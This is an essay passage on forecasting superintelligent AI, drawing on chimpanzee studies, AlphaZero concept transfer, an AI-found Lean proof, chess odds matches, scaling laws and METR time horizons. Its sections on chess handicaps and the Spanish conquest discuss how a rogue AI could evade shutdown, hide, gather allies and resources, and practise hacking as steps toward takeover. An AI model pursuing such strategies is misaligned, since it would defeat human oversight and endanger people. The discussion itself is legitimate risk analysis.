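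In a harder test, 22 chimpanzees saw evidence that undermined an earlier clue but didn't support any other choice. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, which meant the "food" might only have been the picture. In the comparison trials the screen was transparent, so the original clue was as good as before. In a version with sound, a chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then showed it either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. The chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often after seeing the picture or the stone. In 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human-like rational thought, breakthrough study finds*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, called this the most surprising result.

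Other studies fit these results. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees took the certain reward more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, they adjusted their choice. Jones and Call conclude that an animal doesn't need language to reason that if food is in one of two cups and isn't in the first, it must be in the second.

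The evidence that chimpanzees learn from each other's opinions is weaker. In another experiment described in the talk abstract, chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only a competitor had good evidence than when only they did. Chance would produce a difference like that about once in 23 times. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that apes paid more attention to conflicting physical evidence than to a peer who disagreed, while young children did the opposite. This supports Vinding's view that people differ from chimpanzees partly in how strongly they learn from others.

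A chimpanzee can therefore follow evidence quite well and still be unable to think about databases. The researchers gave it a choice between two boxes, and it understood both possible answers. Evidence could change how confident it was in each answer, but no amount of evidence about the boxes would give it the concept of a record or a network. In the same way, a forecaster can respond correctly to every piece of evidence and still miss an outcome she hasn't thought of.

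### Move 37 and the ideas inside AlphaZero

Board games can show what people do with ideas that a superhuman system found first. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals rarely played that far from the edge so early, because it lets the opponent secure territory along the side.

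Some commentators first took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals could then explain how the stone had helped it across the board. They already had the concepts to describe the move, such as influence and territory, but their experience had taught them not to consider it.

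Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas of this kind deliberately and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which they wrote as a vector $v$. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and solved

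$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one at every step. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps the concept simple by setting most entries to zero. For plans that prevent something bad, the researchers reversed the inequality.

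This produced many vectors that were useless or described things chess players already knew. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games described those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. About 17 of every thousand candidates would survive both steps.

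Four grandmasters, who all held or had held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's move counted as the correct answer, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples.

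| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, those gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32. Even with that larger figure, a gain this big would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

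In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where its threats made Black push a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move drew away a pawn that had been protecting Black's king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth six points to the queen's nine by the usual count, and get the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

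The study is good evidence that people can learn some ideas that no person had found. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, because seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. The researchers checked for a similar problem with an earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, which helped it much less, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. They also chose concepts that another program had already learned, and taught them to some of the best players alive, who still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

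### Checking a proof without understanding it

Chess players can replay AlphaZero's moves in a few minutes, but mathematicians now have a much larger superhuman result to study. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that this may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37.

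The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones. A checked proof can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't mean what they think it means, or if the checker has a bug. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to test for such problems. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported within a day that the proof had passed. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers had then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

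People therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand it. Buzzard agreed that understanding was lacking, saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

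At present, the proof is hard to understand largely because it is long, and its readers are like Deutsch's universal explainer with too little time. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a joke, and that the actual length is about 60,000 pages. At ten pages every working day, reading it would take about 24 years. But Alpöge also said that he had let the proof grow and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

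Mathematicians have started to shorten the proof. Two days after the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements, but doesn't prove those thirteen outright. A reader can follow the main argument but has to rely on the Lean check for the rest. By 25 November there was also a shortened version of the Lean proof.

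The proof's ingredients are also more familiar than its length suggests. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A number theorist who opens it finds theorems she has taught, whereas a chimpanzee in the server room recognized nothing. This somewhat supports Hanson and Vinding, although nobody will know how much of the proof people can understand until they have spent longer trying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

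The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a result nobody understands isn't a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. They are right that the Lean code doesn't yet meet this standard. But the dispute is partly about the word "proof", and the Lean check is an excellent reason to believe the theorem whether or not the code is called a proof.

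The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have had to write rules that distinguish correct results from understood ones. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, they did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

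STOC's *Author Video Instructions* now require every author team to submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author presents the main ideas, the difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. The video is an imperfect test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI. Still, the organizers would have no reason to require it if they thought a correct paper showed that its authors understood it.

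### Understanding an idea and predicting it

The grandmasters' first scores come close to measuring how well people can forecast a superhuman player. Although they knew the rules and had studied chess all their lives, they found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles. Their later scores show that they could learn from its ideas, but by then they had seen its moves.

AlphaZero's games supplied a lesson in chess, and Claude and Alpöge supplied one for the Riemann hypothesis, but forecasters of superintelligence have had no such lesson because no superintelligence exists yet to explain its ideas to them.

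Deutsch's position allows for this, since he also thinks nobody can foresee what people will discover. Vinding and Hanson may be right that humans could follow much of what a superintelligence did, but that would not make its inventions any easier to predict.

People could learn more once a superintelligence existed, if it was willing to teach them and they had time to learn. Mathematicians can spend years on the Riemann proof because nothing bad happens while they read it. People who wanted to understand a superintelligence's plan before it acted might have much less time. They also couldn't check the plan with a program like Lean unless somebody first defined what makes a plan safe, precisely enough for a program to test.

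## Whether lessons from chess carry over to the real world

People can predict that Stockfish will beat them at chess even if they can't follow a single one of its moves. This is possible because the rules are fixed and known to both players, and each player wants to checkmate the other. They also start with equal forces, both see the whole board, and use no dice, so skill decides nearly every game. None of these conditions holds completely outside chess, though the differences don't always help the weaker side.

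The laws of physics are as fixed as the rules of chess, but nobody knows everything they allow. People also live by rules they made themselves and, unlike chess players, can change during a contest. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that a more ruthless version of Nazi Germany's forgery of British banknotes during the Second World War could have wrecked the British economy. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued notes that were harder to forge. But a government first has to notice an attack and agree on a response, and a fast opponent might not leave it enough time.

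In chess, one player's win is the other's loss. In the real world, two sides with different aims can often both gain by trading, and a superintelligence that got everything it wanted might leave people better off.

In the real world each side also has secrets. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal thinks that secret information, betrayal and new technology all favor the more intelligent side. That seems plausible, but hidden information also makes luck more important, as in poker, where an expert can easily lose a single hand. Suppose the better side has a 55% chance of winning each independent contest. It then has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. An AI that could compete for money and influence in many small ways would therefore benefit from even a slight advantage. But if people would shut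 it down after a single visible failure, it would have to win every time. Even with a 95% chance of winning each contest, it would have only about a 36% chance of winning twenty in a row.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

The two sides might also start with very unequal forces. If people caught a rogue AI early, it might control little more than the computers it ran on, while they would have armies and power stations. Chess players have long made games between unequal players interesting by having the stronger one start with some pieces missing. titotal used this handicap to test the claim that nobody can expect to beat a far superior opponent.

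titotal has a rating of about 1,100, compared with about 3,550 for Stockfish, so by the Elo formula titotal's chance of winning with equal forces is about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half. Without a rook it was much harder to beat, and titotal needed about fifty games to get one win. The winning method was to avoid serious mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count an extra queen gives a player 39 points of material to the opponent's 30, which is 30% more. If the players then trade off all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and the opponent has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

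Several LessWrong commenters objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for this test. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it doesn't favor moves that would confuse a weak player. Leela's developers have since trained networks specifically for games that Leela starts with a piece missing. These networks avoid trades and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake.

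The training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which Leela started without a knight. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara easily beat a version with no special training. Nine months later, a specially trained version beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. A trained network also beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in somewhat slower games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

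Stronger players then tried to beat Leela. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura lost one match in which Leela started without a knight and another in which it started without a rook. Kaufman also gave results for Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, and Joel Benjamin, who had advised IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match, in a forum exchange with Blass (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). The table also includes a tournament (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025) and a prize challenge (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

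| Date | Human side | Leela starts without | Human's time (plus extra per move) | Leela–human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | a knight | mostly 3 min (2 s) | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Lenderman | a knight | 15 min (10 s) | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Liang | a knight | mostly 3 min (2 s) | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | a knight | 60 min (30 s) | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | a knight | 3 min (2 s) | 8.5–0.5 |
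| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | a knight | a few minutes | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | a rook | 3 min (2 s) | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | a rook | 90 min (30 s) | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, who started without a knight | a queen | 3 min (1 s) | 14–20 |

These matches show roughly how large a gap in skill extra material can offset. The queen made up for about 2,800 rating points when titotal played Stockfish. Against the Leela network trained to play without a queen, a person needs to be near international master level, about 2,400, to break even in fast games. If Leela with all its pieces is about as strong as Stockfish, the queen makes up for only about 1,150 points in those games. The faster pace may explain part of the difference, but the same advantage is clearly worth less against a program that has learned to play without a queen.

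Thinking time matters even more than which piece Leela gives up. From the games without a rook, Leela Chess Zero calculates that Leela played at a level of 2,909 in fast games against top grandmasters but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. In slow games, a human is estimated to break even at a rating of about 2,600 if Leela lacks a knight and 2,400 if it lacks a rook. So having hours instead of minutes to think helped the humans by nearly 600 points, about three times as much as removing a rook instead of a knight. Chess players take turns, so a fast program has to wait for its opponent. In a real conflict, a fast AI could act many times before people had decided on their first response.

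People also have to know how to use an advantage. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook won a game while playing at less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost while playing at more than 90%.

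titotal is right that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory against any amount of resources. But nobody knows what would count as a queen in a conflict with a superintelligence, as titotal acknowledges. The human players also had advantages that people might not have in such a conflict. They knew that the game had started and could see which piece was missing. They could also practice. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of trying, and said that many earlier games against Leela without its queen had helped him.

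One LessWrong commenter said that an outnumbered but smarter AI would avoid open war. It would hide, make allies and gather resources until it was no longer outnumbered, and chess has no moves like these.

### Options the weaker side hasn't considered

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* names this problem. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. People can foresee every strategy in noughts and crosses, because there are at most $9! = 362{,}880$ orders in which to fill the board, and a superintelligence could at best draw. Chess is much richer, but it may have a ceiling too. The best programs mostly draw against each other, and some people think they are already close to the point where a perfect player could only draw against them.

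Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win by using facts that people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognize its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. He wouldn't think of an air conditioner, or recognize a drawing of one as a way to cool a house, because the machine works by compressing a gas, letting it lose heat outdoors and then letting it expand, and he wouldn't know that a gas cools when it expands.

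Someone who didn't understand how an air conditioner works might still predict that it would cool the house, if he had good reason to trust the builder. But the air conditioner works only because the laws of physics allow it. A rich domain contains many options nobody has considered, but that alone doesn't show that any of them would let a small force defeat a large one. Some plans would also be too fragile to use because they would fail if one person behaved unexpectedly.

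The physicist Michael Nielsen treats whether such an option exists as a separate question. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) asks whether there is a cheap and simple way to destroy the world, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". The answer depends on physics and existing technology, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Nielsen found that people's intuitions about it vary greatly. His example is ice-nine, a form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel, which freezes any water it touches and so freezes the oceans. Some people argue that if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen replies that its absence so far makes it unlikely to form by chance in the next thousand years, but is little evidence about whether someone could design it, because even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might never have occurred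 by chance.

### What thinking alone can't provide

If useful options exist, a superintelligence would still have to find them. Nielsen describes three barriers to discovery. The intellectual barrier is that some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence, such as those whose solutions are easy to check but very hard to find. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. Even brilliant physicists had to build a huge particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson. The experimental barrier is that some facts have to be observed.

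Nielsen explains the experimental barrier by imagining someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. This person could perhaps work out that DNA-based life was possible, but not that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolutionary history. Medicine, psychology and climate science all rely heavily on facts like this.

Experiments are less necessary when an accurate theory already covers the relevant facts. Mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, mostly by thinking about what was already known about computation. Presumably this is also one reason AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis without a laboratory. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to find many new phenomena hidden in existing theories, but he doesn't know how far this could go. After about twenty years of work, physicists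 still couldn't derive the equations for flowing water from the quantum theory of its molecules.

The barrier can also be lower than it looks. Nielsen wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun, whose power source nobody could then explain, already showed that enormous releases of energy were possible. That would have been a reason to look for a new source of energy, though it would not have shown how to design a bomb.

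Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used the need for data to argue against an intelligence explosion. An AI that rewrote its own code would have to get better at prediction, which Benthall models with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $D$ is the data. The AI could do the calculation more accurately until it was perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could change $P(H)$, its probability for the hypothesis before seeing the data, but without data it would have no grounds for choosing a better one. It could also get better data, but not just by rewriting itself. For example, suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and a trial gives a result three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The probability that the drug works is then 75%, and even a much more intelligent AI could not justify 99%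 without more evidence.

Benthall is right that there is a limit, but that doesn't establish how far current systems or people are from it. In a rich domain nobody can list all the hypotheses, let alone do the calculation exactly, so there may be a lot of room for better approximations. Data can also go unexplained for decades because nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting in a way Newton's theory didn't account for, and Einstein explained the shift in 1915.

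A capable system could also run experiments to learn what it couldn't work out by thinking. It could earn money, buy equipment and pay people to do the work. Nielsen jokes that physicists could start a hedge fund to pay for their next particle accelerator. Better reasoning also reduces the number of experiments needed. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough to narrow 1,000 possible explanations to one. Testing the explanations one at a time may take 999.

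The experiments would still take time. If each takes a week and depends on the result of the last, ten will take ten weeks, however many laboratories the AI can use. Laboratory work also gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. But an AI might not need to hide its work, because many people want AI to do research and would willingly give it laboratories. Nielsen thinks the understanding behind useful discoveries tends to make harmful ones possible too, so people might not be able to tell which kind of research they were helping with.

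### Limits on prediction in chaotic systems

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly how they work. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting state grow very quickly. If the error doubles every $d$ days, starts at $\delta$ and makes the forecast useless when it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast is useful for

$$T = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

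days. Suppose errors double every two days and the starting error is a thousandth of the largest acceptable one. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends this to only about 40 days.

Sotala thinks similar limits apply to predicting human societies (*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). A superintelligence could not plan the next ten years exactly and expect every person to behave as predicted. But it might not need to, just as a pilot can land a plane by correcting for gusts of wind as they come, without predicting each one. One LessWrong commenter suggested that controlling the world's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. Sotala also points out that the existence of limits doesn't mean humans are close to them, and concludes that AI could become substantially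 better than people at prediction.

Chess is also unusual in that players face the same kind of task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Sotala's review of research on human experts gives this as the main reason chess masters and weather forecasters become very good at their work, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers generally don't. AlphaZero got the same repetition and quick feedback by playing against itself. An AI could practice parts of a takeover this way, such as breaking into computers, but it couldn't rehearse the whole takeover in the real world.

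### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

People who expect a small but more capable force to defeat a large one sometimes cite history instead of chess. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and in August 1521 he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, which had millions of subjects. The Aztecs had never seen horses, steel swords or guns, so they could not have predicted how the Spaniards would fight.

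The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs, however. They had different weapons and experience, but these were not enough by themselves. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and tens of thousands of local allies later joined the siege of the city. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Cortés did not plan the epidemic, and nobody on either side understood how it spread.

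Neither side in the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs had superior intelligence, so the conquest is poor evidence about what such intelligence can do. It is better evidence that the two sides' initial forces can be a bad guide to the result. Cortés got most of his army after he arrived, from people who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and didn't need to know what Spain would do afterwards. An AI could likewise gain allies by helping some people against others.

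The example is also well known because Cortés won. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons but few local allies, and only four of them returned to Spanish territory. Someone who judged the Spaniards' chances from both expeditions would have been much less confident than someone who knew only about Cortés.

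## How far trends in present AI systems can be extended

Forecasters can also start from measurements of AI systems themselves. If a quantity has changed steadily for years, they can extrapolate the trend to systems nobody has built yet. They don't need to know how engineers will make the next improvement, only that improvements will continue at a similar pace. Extrapolation has worked very well for some quantities in AI, but several of the best-known trends changed pace in 2026. Even when a trend holds, forecasters may not be able to tell from it what a future system will be able to do.

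### What a scaling law predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and they adjust it so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Researchers call the model's average error its loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token of a text it was not trained on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95. Researchers also report the perplexity, $e^L$, which in this case is 7, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

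Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training text and the computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

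$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. They estimated $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $\beta = 0.28$ and $E = 1.69$. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimates a model's loss as $E + A/N^{0.34} + B/D^{0.28}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The largest model trained for the paper had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$. With ten times as many of each, it gives $1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$. This would halve the part of the loss above $E$, approximately, and reduce the perplexity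 from 6.9 to 6.1. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so the improvement would require a hundred times as much computing power. Another hundredfold increase would reduce the loss by only about half as much.

Scaling laws have been used to forecast accurately far beyond the available data, which is rare for any technology. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

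But the formula describes one way of building models, and its constants change when developers find better methods or better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data. Better data reduced the computing power these models needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks the computing power needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

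The curve's floor, $E$, is also uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula and estimated $E$ at 1.82 instead of 1.69. A forecaster who extends the curve a long way therefore has to guess where it flattens.

### Why falling loss doesn't reveal which abilities will appear

People mostly want to know whether a model will be able to write a contract or break into a computer, but the formula has no term for either ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Anyone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted that the larger one would fail too.

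Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability $p$ then scores $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, and it reaches 90% when $p$ is 99%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly.

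A sudden jump in a score needn't come from a sudden change in the model. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Partial credit also doesn't always reveal a smooth trend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring. The programmer Simon Willison reported a similar experience in January 2026, writing that two models released late in 2025 were only incrementally better than earlier ones but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

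Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if the other three have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases.

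Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than individual abilities. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text, which is equivalent to predicting it. So a forecaster may have a good idea of the next model's average score without knowing which abilities it will gain.

Even average capability can change without a matching change in loss, because developers now train models in a further stage called reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. *The Case Against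 a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. But over the same period the models rose from 126 to 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. The post quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

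### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do more directly. It times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), which one can write as

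$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If $b$ is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. A company that can't tolerate mistakes may therefore get much less use out of the model than the four hours suggest.

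METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of human labor it can replace with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for four hours, and METR notes that the AI usually finishes much faster than a person. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings.

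The interval was wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks, so few hard ones remained to show where it would fail. Stronger models have since made this worse. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162 on the Epoch index, compared with 150 for Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

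The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and remeasured 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old error bars (METR (2026)). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks, since METR had timed some only a few times and estimated others. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

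The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If a series of models improved steadily, its progress would seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down after that.

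### How errors in a growth rate compound

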